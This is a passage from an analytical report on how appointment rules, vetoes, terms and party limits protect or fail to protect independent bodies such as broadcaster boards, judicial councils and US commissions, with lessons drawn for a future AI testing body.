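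The committee had also approved Hughes's second term in 2025. Neither decision is enough to show how much the veto matters, because chancellors may be choosing acceptable people in expectation of scrutiny, or the committee may be easy to please. Commons committees roughly reflect the strength of the parties, so a government with a large majority usually has most of the votes on them.

### Three fifths to block

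France gives its parliament a veto that is much harder to use. Under Article 13 of the constitution, as amended in 2008, the president's nominees for certain important posts appear before one committee in each chamber. The president cannot appoint a nominee if at least three fifths of the votes cast across the two committees are "no" votes. El Guerrab's *Amendement No CL50* quotes a senator who objected that this amounts to setting the threshold for approval at two fifths.

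| Nominee | Post | For | Against | "No" votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand Munch, 2019 | National Forests Office | 24 | 34 | 35 |
| Emmanuelle Wargon, 2022 | Energy regulator | 43 | 48 | 55 |
| Richard Ferrand, 2025 | Constitutional Council | 39 | 58 | 59 |
| Emmanuel Moulin, 2026 | Central bank | 52 | 58 | 66 |
| François-Noël Buffet, 2026 | Defender of Rights (ombudsman) | 43 | 39 | 50 |

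All five nominees passed, though only Buffet (Clavier, 2026, *Défenseur des droits*) had more votes for than against. In *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle modifiant l'article 13 de la Constitution* (2025), the Socialist senator Kerrouche uses the first three cases to argue that a nominee should need more "yes" votes than "no" votes. Wargon had been a minister under President Macron and had just lost a parliamentary election when Macron proposed her for the energy regulator. Ferrand, a long-standing ally of Macron's, survived by one vote. Abstentions do not count as votes cast, and Kerrouche says the far-right National Rally saved Ferrand by abstaining. If one abstainer had voted no, 59 of the 98 votes cast would have been against Ferrand, just over the three fifths needed to block him.

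Emmanuel Moulin had been Macron's chief of staff (Central Banking, *French lawmakers confirm Moulin as next BdF governor*), so he would probably fail the executive ties criterion that Ioannidou and colleagues apply to governors. At his hearing, he raised the question of his independence himself and said he had always been a public servant, having spent 23 of his 30 working years in state service. The National Assembly's committee voted against him, but too few members of the Senate's committee opposed him to complete the veto (Sorrentino 2026, *Banque de France, a painful OK for the appointment of Emmanuel Moulin*).

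Kerrouche's rule would have stopped four of the five if everyone had voted the same way. But under a stricter rule, members of the president's camp might have been less willing to cast protest votes that could block a nominee, and the president might have chosen different people. Kerrouche also concedes that majorities against a nominee are rare. The French rule may therefore deter the most unpopular choices, but a president who can rely on two fifths of the votes can appoint a nominee whom everyone else opposes.

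### Hearings that do not bind

For many other British posts, a parliamentary committee can question the minister's preferred candidate but cannot block the appointment. Gordon Brown proposed these pre-appointment hearings in 2007, which at first covered just over 50 posts. Under the Cabinet Office's current guidance (2026), an advisory panel first reports which applicants are appointable. The minister picks one, and the committee may then hold a public hearing and publish its opinion. A minister who wants to go ahead despite the committee's concerns should write to its chair and respond to each concern.

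The committee never learns the names of the other applicants, so it cannot say that the minister passed over someone better. It also cannot extend the system to a new body, because the responsible minister must agree to add a post to the list.

Two studies by the Constitution Unit, a research centre at University College London, measured the effects of pre-appointment hearings. In the first 20 hearings, one committee opposed a candidate, and the government appointed that person anyway. Nine of 70 hearings between 2010 and 2016 raised concerns. Hazell (2018) writes in *Pre-appointment scrutiny hearings* that four of those nine candidates withdrew and two more took the job but later resigned. Withdrawals thus followed about 6 percent of the 70 hearings. Hazell, a former director of the unit, also counts the two resignations as successes, which is generous because people resign for many reasons.

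Democratic Audit's *Select committee pre-appointment hearings have helped rebalance the relationship between the government* (2015) gives a higher figure, 13 of 59 candidates, but this includes every candidate who divided a committee. But Civil Service World's *PACAC calls for MPs to be given a vote* reported that a Commons committee complained in 2018 that ministers had rejected most negative reports, "sometimes apparently out of hand". That year the government appointed Tina Stowell, a former Conservative leader of the House of Lords, to chair the Charity Commission, although the committee that questioned her had unanimously refused to back her.

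The complaint and Hazell's figures are compatible, because five of his nine criticized candidates still took up their posts. Hazell adds that the hearings deter ministers from excessive patronage. This is plausible, but nobody can count the names ministers decided not to put forward. He also warns that people with little experience of public life do worse at hearings. That could matter for a technical body, where the best candidate may be a researcher who has never faced a hostile politician.

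### Five and a half years without agreement in Spain

Requiring broad agreement constrains governments more than a weak veto does, but it can also delay appointments for years. In Spain, parliament elects the 20 members of the General Council of the Judiciary, which appoints senior judges. Election takes a three-fifths majority, or 210 of the 350 seats in the lower house. The members' mandate expired in December 2018, and the parties did not agree on replacements until 25 June 2024. The old members stayed in office throughout (International IDEA, *Agreement reached to renew judicial service commission, ending five-year stalemate*, 2024).

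The old council had a conservative majority dating from when the conservative People's Party (PP) was in government. The PP tried to preserve that majority after losing power in 2018, according to Nordot's *Spain's socialists and conservatives end dispute over judicial posts*. This resembles the last row of the first table, where the old head stays on and three fifths must consent. The governing Socialists had no realistic way to reach 210 seats without the PP, which already had the council it wanted. Each side accused the other of trying to control the courts, and both could have been right.

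From March 2021 the council had only limited powers, which made it harder to fill judicial posts (Tieslietu padome, Latvia's judicial council, 2024). This made failing to agree more harmful, which in theory should have pushed the parties towards a deal, but they took more than three further years to reach one. The empty judgeships mainly hurt the courts and people waiting for judgments, and hardly affected the politicians who could have ended the dispute.

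Outside pressure probably did more. The European Commission began mediating in January 2024. The Council of Europe's anti-corruption group adopted a harsh report on 21 June, and Ara's *The harsh setback for Europe that led to a PP-PSOE agreement* (2025) credits the report with producing a deal four days later. But the parties had already been talking for months, so the report may only have sped up the deal.

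The agreement shows another weakness of supermajorities. The Socialists and the PP each chose ten of the 20 members, according to The Corner's *Government and opposition reach agreement on renewal of General Council*. The rule stopped either party from taking the whole council, but it did not make them look for people both trusted. The parties also agreed that the council's own decisions and appointments would need a three-fifths vote, ElNacional.cat reported. That is 12 of the 20 votes, so neither party's ten members can act without help from the other's, and the next deadlock could happen inside the council.

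### Deadlines, tie-breakers and holdovers

A deadline does little unless something happens when it passes. If the nominee takes office automatically, the president in the example can nominate a 9 and wait. If the nomination lapses, a senate that likes the old head can let the deadline pass. A deadline helps most when missing it leads to an outcome that both sides want to avoid, and Spain's experience suggests that this outcome has to hurt the negotiators personally.

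A tie-breaker takes the decision away from the president and the senate if they cannot agree. Suppose that after six months a lottery with equal odds decides between the president's choice, at 9, and the senate's, at 5. The deciding senator, whose ideal is 5, would end up 2 points from it on average, and so would accept anyone up to 7 to avoid the lottery. The president would do no better on average by waiting for the lottery, and so can nominate a 7. A court or an expert panel could break the tie instead, but both sides would then have a reason to try to control it.

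A holdover rule, which keeps the old head in office until a successor arrives, prevents the president from installing a loyal acting head. But it also favors whichever side likes the old head. For example, a government whose ally holds the post can let the term expire and never nominate anyone. A time limit on the holdover reduces this problem if the next person in line is not the government's choice either. On a board, the remaining members can take over, as they did at the OBR. This works well if they went through the same consent procedure and there are enough of them to act.

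The best time to set the default rule for deadlocked appointments is when the legislature creates the oversight body. At that point, nobody knows which party will be in power at the first deadlock or whose ally will be in the post, so neither side can tell which rule would favour it.

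## How broadcasters' governing boards are filled

Ministers who want to influence a public broadcaster cannot follow all of the hundreds of decisions its journalists make each day, but they can try to choose its board, which supervises the broadcaster and often picks its chief executive. Countries fill these boards in three main ways, and many countries combine them.

Under the BBC's current charter, UK ministers choose five of the board's 14 members: the chair and one member for each of the four nations. They need the devolved governments' agreement on the members for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The board itself chooses the other nine, including the director-general.

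Elsewhere parliament chooses the board, which in practice means the parties do. A 2006 Spanish law required the two chambers to elect the 12 board members of the broadcaster RTVE by two-thirds majorities. In 2012 a government with an absolute majority in parliament removed this safeguard with a decree that made an absolute majority sufficient.

Germany gives most seats to social groups such as churches, unions and employers' associations, which each send a delegate. The delegates are supposed to represent the general public rather than the group that sent them.

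*The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters* (Hanretty, 2009) describes a meeting at which Italians asked how a board chosen by a British minister could protect political minorities. The British replied that a minister of the Queen was no longer merely a party representative, which left the Italians silent and "dismayed". Government appointment depends on ministers' self-restraint, and the other two models are meant to work without it.

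### The ZDF judgment

The German model did not keep politicians out either. In 2009 the conservative majority on the Administrative Council of ZDF, a national television broadcaster, decided not to extend chief editor Nikolaus Brender's contract. According to Observacom, the states of Hamburg and Rhineland-Palatinate then asked the country's highest court to review ZDF's governing treaty.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 25 March 2014* describes two supervisory bodies. The 77-member Television Council set programme guidelines and elected the director-general, which required three fifths of its members. The 14-member Administrative Council supervised the business side and had a say in senior appointments. Dismissing a director-general required three fifths of both councils.

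The court classed 34 of the Television Council's members, or 44 percent, as part of the state or close to it. They were the delegates of the 16 federal states, the federal government, the political parties and the municipalities. Electing a director-general required 47 votes, so any 31 members could block a candidate. On the Administrative Council the share was about 43 percent, which the European Audiovisual Observatory notes was also a blocking minority.

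Beyond those seats, the state premiers directly picked another 16 members of the Television Council, who were meant to represent areas of social life. This brought the number of seats subject to politicians' influence to 50 of 77. Members also prepared decisions in informal "circles of friends", organised largely along party lines.

The court reads the freedom of broadcasting in the German constitution as a duty to have programmes reflect the range of opinion in society. People who compete for public office have an interest in how the news covers them, so they must not control the bodies that supervise it. But the court did not want to exclude them, because politicians bring a perspective of their own and the state is responsible for organising public broadcasting. It therefore required at least two independent members for each political one, which caps the political share at one third. The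 cap also applies to committees, because small committees settle much of the business in advance.

A one-third cap on political members prevents them from blocking a three-fifths vote on their own. ZDF's Television Council shrank to 60 members in January 2016, as Observacom's *Public Media in Germany* reports, so at most 20 can now come from politics, five fewer than the 25 needed to block such a vote. The court also wanted to make politicians less likely to act together, even when they belong to different parties.

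A member counts as political if they hold or compete for political power. This includes ministers, members of parliament, mayors and party delegates, but not judges or university representatives, although the state pays many of them.

The rules for the remaining two thirds matter at least as much, because a government that picks the "independent" members can get around any cap. The court held that the premiers may reject a social group's nominee only in exceptional cases and for specific legal reasons. Leading party officials cannot take these seats, but ordinary party members can. Members of either kind can be dismissed only for an important reason; previously, the states and parties could recall their delegates at any time. The law must also make the councils' work reasonably transparent and prevent the same large associations from holding the seats permanently.

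The cap still applies according to the offices members hold, so it does not cover a union or church delegate who may reliably side with one party. The circles of friends also remain legal. The court expected that they would no longer simply mirror the parties in a properly composed council, but this may turn out to be wrong. One of the eight judges, Andreas Paulus, dissented in part because he thought the cap allowed the state too much influence.

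### Legal protection at 36 broadcasters

Hanretty's study tests whether the law makes a difference across 36 broadcasters, mostly European. It measures actual independence by how often chief executives change and whether they change with the government:

I = 1 − (TOR + VUL) / 2

TOR is the turnover rate, which is 1 divided by the average tenure in years. VUL, for vulnerability, is the share of changes of government after which the chief executive also changed within six months. If a broadcaster's chief executives last five years on average, its TOR is 0.2. If its chief executive also changes within six months after two in five changes of government, its VUL is 0.4 and it scores 0.7. The data cover 266 chief executives. Switzerland's broadcaster scored highest, at 0.96. The BBC scored 0.89, Poland's TVP 0.75, South Africa's SABC 0.59 and Hungary's MTV 0.36. None of MTV's directors-general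 had completed a full term, and six of the fourteen had lasted less than a year.

The legal protection index also runs from 0 to 1. Half of it covers appointments, with points for long terms, an appointing body outside the executive, and limits on dismissal. The other half covers ways to punish or reward a broadcaster between appointments, such as an annual budget vote or a rule requiring a minister's permission to borrow.

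Broadcasters with better legal protection were more independent. In Hanretty's preferred model, a law scoring 0.1 higher goes with a statistically significant increase of about 0.04 in the independence score (p = 0.02). The gap between the weakest law in the sample (0.15) and the strongest (0.82) would correspond to a difference of about 0.28 in independence, roughly the distance between the BBC and a broadcaster like SABC. By contrast, researchers found that better laws did not bring more independent governors at central banks, although those studies judged the person appointed, while Hanretty counts departures.

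Some of Hanretty's illustrations make the effect of legal protection look larger than it is. Hanretty writes that going from no protection to full protection would take a broadcaster from negligible to almost total independence, but the estimate implies a rise of only 0.41. Hanretty also predicts that Spain's 2006 law would raise RTVE's independence from 0.49 to 0.78. The law raised RTVE's legal protection score by 0.3, which accounts for about 0.12 of that predicted rise. The rest comes from assuming that RTVE, which had been less independent than the model predicted, would rise to the predicted level.

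The other influence in the model is the market for news, which Hanretty measures by newspaper circulation per 1,000 people in 1975. Where many people read newspapers, journalists formed strong associations and press agencies developed rules for neutral reporting. Broadcasters adopted these practices and hired staff from the press. Politicians who see journalists as professionals rather than partisans have less to gain from replacing them. Doubling circulation is associated with a score about 0.09 higher, the same increase as for a 0.2 improvement in the law. The law, the news market and an adjustment for inflated circulation figures in former communist countries together explain over half of the variation in scores. Adding party polarisation and the partisanship of the civil service explained little more.

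This suggests that shared professional standards among testers might protect an AI oversight body as well as its statute does. But journalists took decades to develop such standards, and a legislature cannot enact them.

The study provides little evidence about appointment rules in particular, because countries that score well on appointments also score well on the other half of the index (the correlation is 0.91). The data therefore cannot separate the effect of a good appointment procedure from that of secure funding. A government that respects the broadcaster's independence might also both pass a protective law and leave the broadcaster alone, in which case the law would not be what protected it. Hanretty replies that laws are hard to change and that most reforms reduced politicians' discretion. This answer is weaker for parliamentary systems in which a disciplined majority can change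 a law in weeks.

In Italy, Rai scored 0.81 under a 1975 law and 0.42 from 1993 to 2004, under a new law that gave board members terms of only two years. The drop is larger than the model predicts, and Italy's old party system was collapsing at the same time, so the short terms probably explain only part of it.

### What turnover misses

A long tenure can be a sign of obedience, as it can for central bank governors. Hanretty thinks obedience explains few of the long tenures, since only 12 of the 266 stayed more than twelve years, but names Ettore Bernabei of Rai as an exception.

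The index can also miss political influence because of timing. After winning the Italian election of May 2001, Silvio Berlusconi's government had to wait nine months for the Rai board's term to expire, so the changes that followed fell outside the six-month window. In the United States, three presidents of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting resigned in the July before a close presidential election. They may have resigned because they expected pressure, which the index cannot measure before it occurs.

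The measure works worst where one party stays in power. Hungary had no change of governing party between 2010 and 2026, so VUL has nothing to count for those years. A loyal chief executive who served eight years under such a government would produce a score of about 0.94, close to Switzerland's, and the score would fall when a new government removed the loyalist. Polls in five countries match the ranking, which provides some reassurance about the older data. For example, 42 percent of Britons thought the BBC independent of government, while 4 percent of Italians placed Rai "outside of politics".

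### Partisan boards and balanced boards

Hanretty also examined who sat on the boards in Britain, Ireland, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Denmark. Boards had more partisans when there were more veto holders, and government nomination produced the least partisan boards. This contradicted the theory that more veto holders would mean fewer partisans because each could refuse the others' loyalists.

When parliament has to fill a whole board rather than one post, each party can name its own people. For twelve seats, this is much quicker than finding twelve people whom everyone trusts. The result is a board full of partisans on which no party has a majority, like Spain's judicial council after the 2024 deal.

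Whether a board appointed by a minister is safer than one filled by party quota depends on the government. A minister who can choose freely can appoint twelve neutral people or twelve loyalists, and in Britain and Ireland custom usually discouraged ministers from appointing loyalists. Countries whose politicians trusted each other less may have adopted party quotas for that reason, so the comparison with Britain and Ireland does not show that Italy would have had neutral boards if a minister had chosen them.

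### Hungary's nine-year terms

Hungary's Fidesz party won two thirds of parliament in 2010 and created a Media Council to regulate the media and oversee public broadcasting. Parliament elected the council's five members to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote. These safeguards, though strong on paper, didn't prevent political capture because Fidesz had enough votes to fill every seat alone. The long terms then protected its choices. The council's president, Monika Karas, left in late 2021, a few months before an election, and András Koltay took over for a new nine-year term. If Fidesz had lost that election, the next government would have had Koltay as council president until 2030.

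Fidesz lost the April 2026 election. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, according to Report's *Hungarian parliament elects Peter Magyar as prime minister* (2026), so it too had a two-thirds majority. Three Tisza members introduced a media bill on 12 June, and parliament passed it on 23 June by 145 votes to 39. According to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts media law, effectively abolishing current public media* (2026), the law ended the terms of the whole Media Council and the broadcaster's top executives, and dissolved the broadcaster, replacing it with two new companies. Koltay left office on 1 July. That month the broadcaster suspended its news and, according to CPJ's *Hungary’s initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026), apologised on screen for years of lying.

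The nine-year terms therefore protected appointees only until another party won two thirds of the seats. A new government with 55 percent would have had to keep Koltay in office, but one with 67 percent could remove him by statute within two months of taking power.

The new council's president serves five years and the members four. Governing and opposition parties each propose members, but parliament still elects them by two thirds, so Tisza can refuse the opposition's nominees and the opposition cannot refuse Tisza's. infoGyőr (2026) reported the first votes, on 22 September:

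| Nominee | Proposed by | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gábor Polyák (president) | Parliament's culture committee | 132 | 52 | Elected |
| Márta Bencsik | Tisza | 186 | 0 | Elected |
| Bea Bodrogi | Tisza | 187 | 0 | Elected |
| Krisztina Nagy | Tisza | 187 | 0 | Elected |
| Máté Tóth | Mi Hazánk (far right) | 171 | 9 | Elected |
| László Szabó | Fidesz | 72 | 95 | Refused |
| Ferenc Pindroch | KDNP (Fidesz's ally) | 78 | 84 | Refused |

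Most Fidesz and KDNP members must have voted for Tisza's three candidates, since nobody voted against two of them. Tisza mostly did not support Szabó in return, but at least 14 of its members did, since the opposition parties together have only 58 seats. Support for Szabó fell to 52 votes in a second round on 13 October, according to *Egy tagot választottak a Médiatanácsba* (Ancsy, 2026). Tóth had meanwhile resigned because Mi Hazánk had made him a deputy leader, which was incompatible with the post, and parliament elected a replacement by 189 votes to 1.

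KDNP then proposed a former head of Hungarian Radio, and parliament accepted him. The culture committee declined to back Fidesz's second candidate and, on 23 November, its third, by four votes to four with three abstentions (Gondola's *Nem támogatták a Fidesz jelöltjét a médiatanácsba* (2026)). The council can work without a Fidesz member, so the majority has little reason to compromise. Tisza's supporters could reply that the veto keeps out propagandists and that KDNP filled its seat by offering someone acceptable. Both points are fair, but a government that selects which of its opponents may sit on the regulator has more power than the party quotas alone would give it.

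Hungarian law creates a separate nine-member Independent Public Media Board for public broadcasting. Governing parties nominate three members, opposition parties three and professional media organisations three. A further council of 18, with delegates from bodies such as the Academy of Sciences and the churches, writes the broadcaster's public service charter (Sorbán 2026, *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting*). Hungary has in effect combined the party and social group models.

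No single party controls the board, but six of its nine members come from parties, twice the share that the German one-third test would allow. The president of the National Association of Hungarian Journalists argued that the professionals needed a majority. Serdült (2026), in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, judged that the bill followed European practice in many respects but kept some rules that a government could abuse, and that much would depend on political will and the choice of leaders.

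The board had still not chosen a chief executive in November. It advertised the post and, when applications closed, published the names of all 27 applicants, which Németh (2026) reprinted in *Itt a névsor, huszonheten pályáznak a közmédia vezetésére*. British parliamentary committees never get such a list. If the board passes over strong candidates to appoint a Tisza loyalist, outsiders will at least be able to see it.

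Parliament passed the law in eleven days without public consultation. The International Press Institute's statement *Hungary* (2026) accepted the haste as justified after an election. The government promised a fuller law, with consultation, in the autumn. The Committee to Protect Journalists warned that the opportunity would be lost if one party's control replaced another's.

### Poland's two takeovers

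In Poland, the Law and Justice party (PiS) won the 2015 election and within weeks passed an act that ended the terms of the public broadcasters' boards and let the treasury minister appoint new ones. A former PiS politician, Jacek Kurski, became head of TVP, the public television broadcaster. In 2016 parliament moved the power of appointment to a new five-member National Media Council. The lower house elected three members, and the president appointed two from opposition nominees. PiS filled its three seats with sitting members of parliament. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled that year that the government had wrongly sidelined the broadcasting regulator named in the constitution, but PiS left the new council in charge.

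The council's members had six-year terms, and a second set took office in 2022. When Donald Tusk's coalition came to power in December 2023, it faced a PiS majority on the council until 2028 and a president, Andrzej Duda, who could veto any new media law. The culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, bypassed the council and the president by treating the broadcasters as ordinary state-owned companies and using the state's rights as shareholder to dismiss their boards. After Duda vetoed the broadcasters' funding, Sienkiewicz put them into liquidation.

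The coalition argued that the 2016 ruling had made the council's role unlawful, so company law applied instead. Critics, including some unsympathetic to PiS, answered that a minister had again replaced the management of public television by a method the media laws did not provide for. The tribunal ruled against the minister in January 2024, but the government did not accept its authority because PiS had appointed some of its judges irregularly. Coverage became less one-sided, but any later government that owns the shares could follow the same precedent.

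Liquidation was meant to be temporary, but TVP was still formally in liquidation two years later. A lasting settlement needs a law signed by President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS backed in the 2025 election, or a three-fifths vote in the lower house to override his veto. The coalition does not have those votes. The long terms and vetoes that PiS left behind did not keep its people in their jobs at TVP, but they prevented a lawful replacement for the system.

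### South Africa and the missing board

South Africa's procedure looks better than most. The public nominates candidates for the board of the South African Broadcasting Corporation, a parliamentary committee interviews them, the National Assembly recommends twelve, and the president appoints them. The weakness was below the board, where the communications minister claimed a right to approve the top executives.

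A careful procedure for appointing a board gives little protection if a minister controls who runs the organisation beneath it. In 2014 South Africa's communications minister, Faith Muthambi, confirmed Hlaudi Motsoeneng as chief operating officer of the South African Broadcasting Corporation (SABC), although the country's ombudsman had found months earlier that he had lied about finishing school. In 2016, before local elections, Motsoeneng banned footage of violent protests, and the SABC dismissed journalists who objected. A High Court ruled in 2017 that only the board may appoint the executives.

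The SABC board's term expired in October 2022. Parliament sent its twelve nominees to President Cyril Ramaphosa in December, but he did not appoint them until April, so the SABC had no board for about six months. The president had little power under the law to refuse the appointments, but he could delay them.

### The BBC and ministers' restraint

The BBC's high score in Hanretty's data predates two disputes that tested the British custom. Richard Sharp, a former banker and Conservative donor, became chair in 2021 after passing both a selection panel and a parliamentary hearing. While seeking the job, he had helped to connect the head of the civil service with a businessman who was offering financial help to the prime minister, Boris Johnson. Sharp told neither the panel nor the committee, so neither could take this into account. An inquiry by the barrister Adam Heppinstall found in 2023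 that Sharp had broken the rules on public appointments, and Sharp resigned. Heppinstall also warned that press briefings about the government's favourite may discourage others from applying.

The Johnson government appointed Robbie Gibb, a former communications director for the Conservative prime minister Theresa May, to the BBC board in 2021. The Conservatives later gave him a second term that runs to 2028, well into the Labour government that succeeded them. In November 2025 the director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news resigned after criticism of the BBC's misleading edit of a speech by President Trump. Some critics accused Gibb of driving a campaign about bias from inside the board, which he denied. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said the charter set a strict legal threshold for dismissing a board member. Her critics wanted him removed, but a rule that let her remove him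 would also let the next government remove her appointees.

Gibb was one of 14 members and could not outvote the others, so any influence he had came through persuasion, which appointment statistics do not measure. Davie's exit after about five years would slightly raise the BBC's turnover rate and so lower its independence score. It would not affect the vulnerability measure, because it came 16 months after the change of government.

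The charter expires at the end of 2027. In December 2025 the government opened the review of its successor with a consultation paper, which raised the question of whether ministers should have a smaller role in board appointments, a decision that ministers themselves will make.

### What European law requires

The European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation, has applied in most respects since August 2025. Article 5 requires member states to choose the head or management board of a public broadcaster through an open and transparent procedure, with criteria set in advance. Terms must be long enough for the person to be independent. Dismissal is allowed only exceptionally, when someone no longer meets the conditions for the job. Anyone dismissed must get reasons, advance notice and access to a court. States must also provide adequate and predictable funding and have an independent body monitor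 compliance.

These rules cover the managers. The Act leaves the composition of supervisory boards largely to national law and contains no cap like Germany's. A government could therefore run a competition for chief executive that meets every requirement while its allies on the supervisory board choose the winner.

The dismissal rule also creates a problem for reformers. Hungary's law ended executives' terms all at once, which is hard to reconcile with a standard based on whether each individual still meets the conditions. IPI nevertheless found the law broadly in line with the Act, and Sorbán notes that the European Commission and the European Board for Media Services still have to assess it. An objection would give a captured broadcaster's managers the protection written for independent ones, but without one, the next government with a large majority could cite Hungary's law to justify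 ending executives' terms the same way.

When the Act took effect, press freedom groups complained that many governments had not adapted their laws. Orbán's government in Hungary had already asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul it. In December 2025 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against Hungary. Such proceedings can end in fines, but normally only after the court rules against a state and the state ignores the ruling, which takes years. Hungarian voters removed the government four months after the proceedings began.

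## Terms, staggered seats, party limits and vacancies

A new government that cannot dismiss a board's members has to wait for their terms to end. If the terms are staggered, the wait depends on the number of seats and the length of each term.

### The wait for a majority

Suppose a board has N seats with terms of T years, and the terms end at even intervals. One seat then opens every T/N years. If N is odd, a majority is (N + 1)/2 seats, so a government that starts with no supporters on the board waits up to

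W = (N + 1)/2 × T/N

years. The Board of Governors of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) has seven seats and 14-year terms. A seat opens every two years, and a majority of four takes eight years, which is normally the longest a president can serve. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five seats and five-year terms, so a seat opens every year and a majority takes three years. The wait is a little shorter if a term happens to end soon after the government takes office.

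Few Fed governors serve their full 14-year terms. In *Disappearing Commissioners*, Feinstein and Zaring (2024) studied the service records of 684 former members of eleven US commissions and found that Fed governors had stayed 6.6 years on average. At that rate, one of the board's seven seats opens about every eleven months, and a president can appoint a majority in 3.8 years. Resignations therefore shorten the wait for a majority from two presidential terms to slightly less than one.

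| Board | Seats | Legal term | Wait by legal term | Average service | Wait by average service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years | 8.0 years | 6.6 years | 3.8 years |
| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 years | 4.2 years | 5.4 years | 3.3 years |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 5 | 5 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years | 2.7 years |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 5 | 5 years | 3.0 years | 4.1 years | 2.4 years |

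These averages are rough, because the Fed's includes governors from before 1935, when terms were shorter, and the NRC's includes members of its predecessor agency. They also don't show how departures differ by party. *Not-So-Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis, 2008) found that after the presidency changed parties, commissioners from the new president's party left about eleven months before their terms ended, and those from the other party only four or five months before. An opponent who resigns gives the new president a seat to fill, so many stay on even after their terms expire. Departing presidents also tend to give their own partisans the seats with the most time left in the term.

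Devins and Lewis measured how long presidents from Warren Harding to George W. Bush took to appoint a majority of the members at twelve commissions, not including the Fed. The average was 26 months, close to the estimates for the five-seat boards in the table.

The wait may be getting shorter. Feinstein and Zaring found that commissioners other than the chair served an average of 6.0 years if they joined in the 1980s and 3.9 years if they joined in the 2010s. On a five-seat board, that would reduce the wait from 3.6 years to 2.3. The 3.9 figure is probably too low because the study leaves out commissioners still serving in early 2022, so someone who joined in 2018 would be counted only if they left within about four years. But the average had already fallen to 4.8 years for those who joined in the 2000s, a figure this omission hardly affects.

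At-will removal makes the length of the term almost irrelevant. If three of five commissioners oppose a new president, the president can dismiss all three on the first day and then needs only enough confirmations to reach a quorum. The Senate confirmed each of Ronald Reagan's first five new commissioners in under a month. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on removal, the president can probably dismiss members of most US commissions at will. The Fed is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection from such removal the same day.

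Devins and Lewis concluded in 2008 that legal limits on appointment and removal slowed presidents down. In *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, Devins (2026) now argues that political give-and-take matters more than how Congress designs an agency or what the Supreme Court says about removal.

### The chair's shorter term

A president may gain a good deal of control over a commission without a majority on it. At many US commissions the chair decides which proposals come to a vote, sets budget priorities and hires the staff. Feinstein and Zaring report that one chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred career officials from talking to the other commissioners without permission. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the president can make any sitting member chair at any time, so a president may be able to install a friendly chair immediately.

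The Fed's chair has a separate four-year term and needs separate Senate consent. Jerome Powell's second term as chair ended on 15 May 2026. The Senate had confirmed Kevin Warsh that week by 54 votes to 45, but he had not yet taken the oath. The board voted 5–1, with one abstention, to make Powell temporary chair (Quartz, 2026). The two governors who did not vote for this, Bowman and Miran, supported a temporary chair but wanted a time limit of between a week and a month (*Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle W. Bowman*, 2026). Warsh took the oath a week later (WDEF, *Kevin Warsh sworn in as new Fed chair at White House*, 2026).

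The dispute about the time limit was therefore reasonable but had no practical effect. By default, the Fed's board picks a temporary chair from among its members, so the president cannot install one. Without a time limit, though, a board that disliked the president's choice would have some reason to hope for delays.

The change of chair did not bring President Trump any closer to a majority. He had appointed three of the seven governors to the board, and Warsh replaced one of them, Stephen Miran. Powell, whom President Obama first appointed to the board, stayed on as an ordinary governor, with a term that runs until January 2028. If he had left, as former chairs usually do, Trump could have filled a fourth seat. Williams (2026), in *Who really controls the Fed board?*, suggests that Powell's presence and the board's lack of explicit rules for governing itself could lead to a power struggle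 unlike any in a generation.

### Reappointment and single terms

The hope of a second term can put a lot of pressure on an official, even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose the head of an AI testing body is in the last year of a five-year term when a leading domestic model fails a safety test. If publishing the result would cut the head's chance of a second term from 80 percent to 30 percent, it would reduce their expected time in the job by half a term, or two and a half years.

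A single term removes this pressure without necessarily reducing experience. A five-year term with an 80 percent chance of renewal gives nine years of expected service (5 + 0.8 × 5), the same as a single nine-year term. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve one eight-year term. The Fed mixes the two systems. A governor who has served a full 14-year term cannot be reappointed, but the chair can get another term as chair, which gives the most powerful member the most reason to please the president.

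Where an appointment needs legislators' consent, they can also block or delay reappointment. In December 2024 the Senate narrowly rejected another term for Lauren McFerran, chair of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). Confirming her would have kept a Democratic majority on the board well into Trump's presidency. Renewal can be slow even for an ally. Devins and Lewis found that Reagan's renominated commissioners waited over four months on average for the Senate, although it confirmed his new nominees quickly.

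Second terms may be getting rarer in the United States. Devins and Lewis found that by George W. Bush's presidency, the average commissioner left only two months before the end of a term, compared with nine to seventeen months for most of the twentieth century. Feinstein and Zaring found shorter service, which seems to contradict this. Both findings could be right if more commissioners finish their terms but fewer serve another.

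Single terms also have drawbacks. An official who cannot stay will start looking for the next job, perhaps at a company the body oversees, so the rule may reduce political capture somewhat but increase industry capture. A ban on working for those companies for a year or two would help, but it would also deter some candidates. A single term must also be fairly long, so a government that appoints the wrong person in good faith has to wait years to replace them.

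When a member of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission resigns, the replacement serves only the rest of that term, and the next full term starts on the date the old one was due to end. This keeps the seats opening at regular intervals, but someone appointed for the last 18 months must soon leave or seek reappointment. Giving every replacement a full term avoids this problem, but if three of five members resign in the same year, one government fills a majority of the seats and all three new terms end together.

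### Party limits

More than half of the US government's boards and commissions limit how many members may belong to the same party, typically to three of five. Sceptics used to say that presidents got around these limits by choosing members of the other party who agreed with them. Richard Nixon, for example, filled a Democratic seat on the FCC with James Quello, who had given $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign.

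*Partisan Balance with Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) tested this with data on 578 people appointed to 23 agencies by six presidents between 1979 and 2014. It estimated each person's views from campaign donations, on a scale from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). The average donor is at 0, and one point is one standard deviation.

| President | Appointees from own party | Appointees from outside the party | Gap |
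|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (D) | −0.49 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Reagan (R) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
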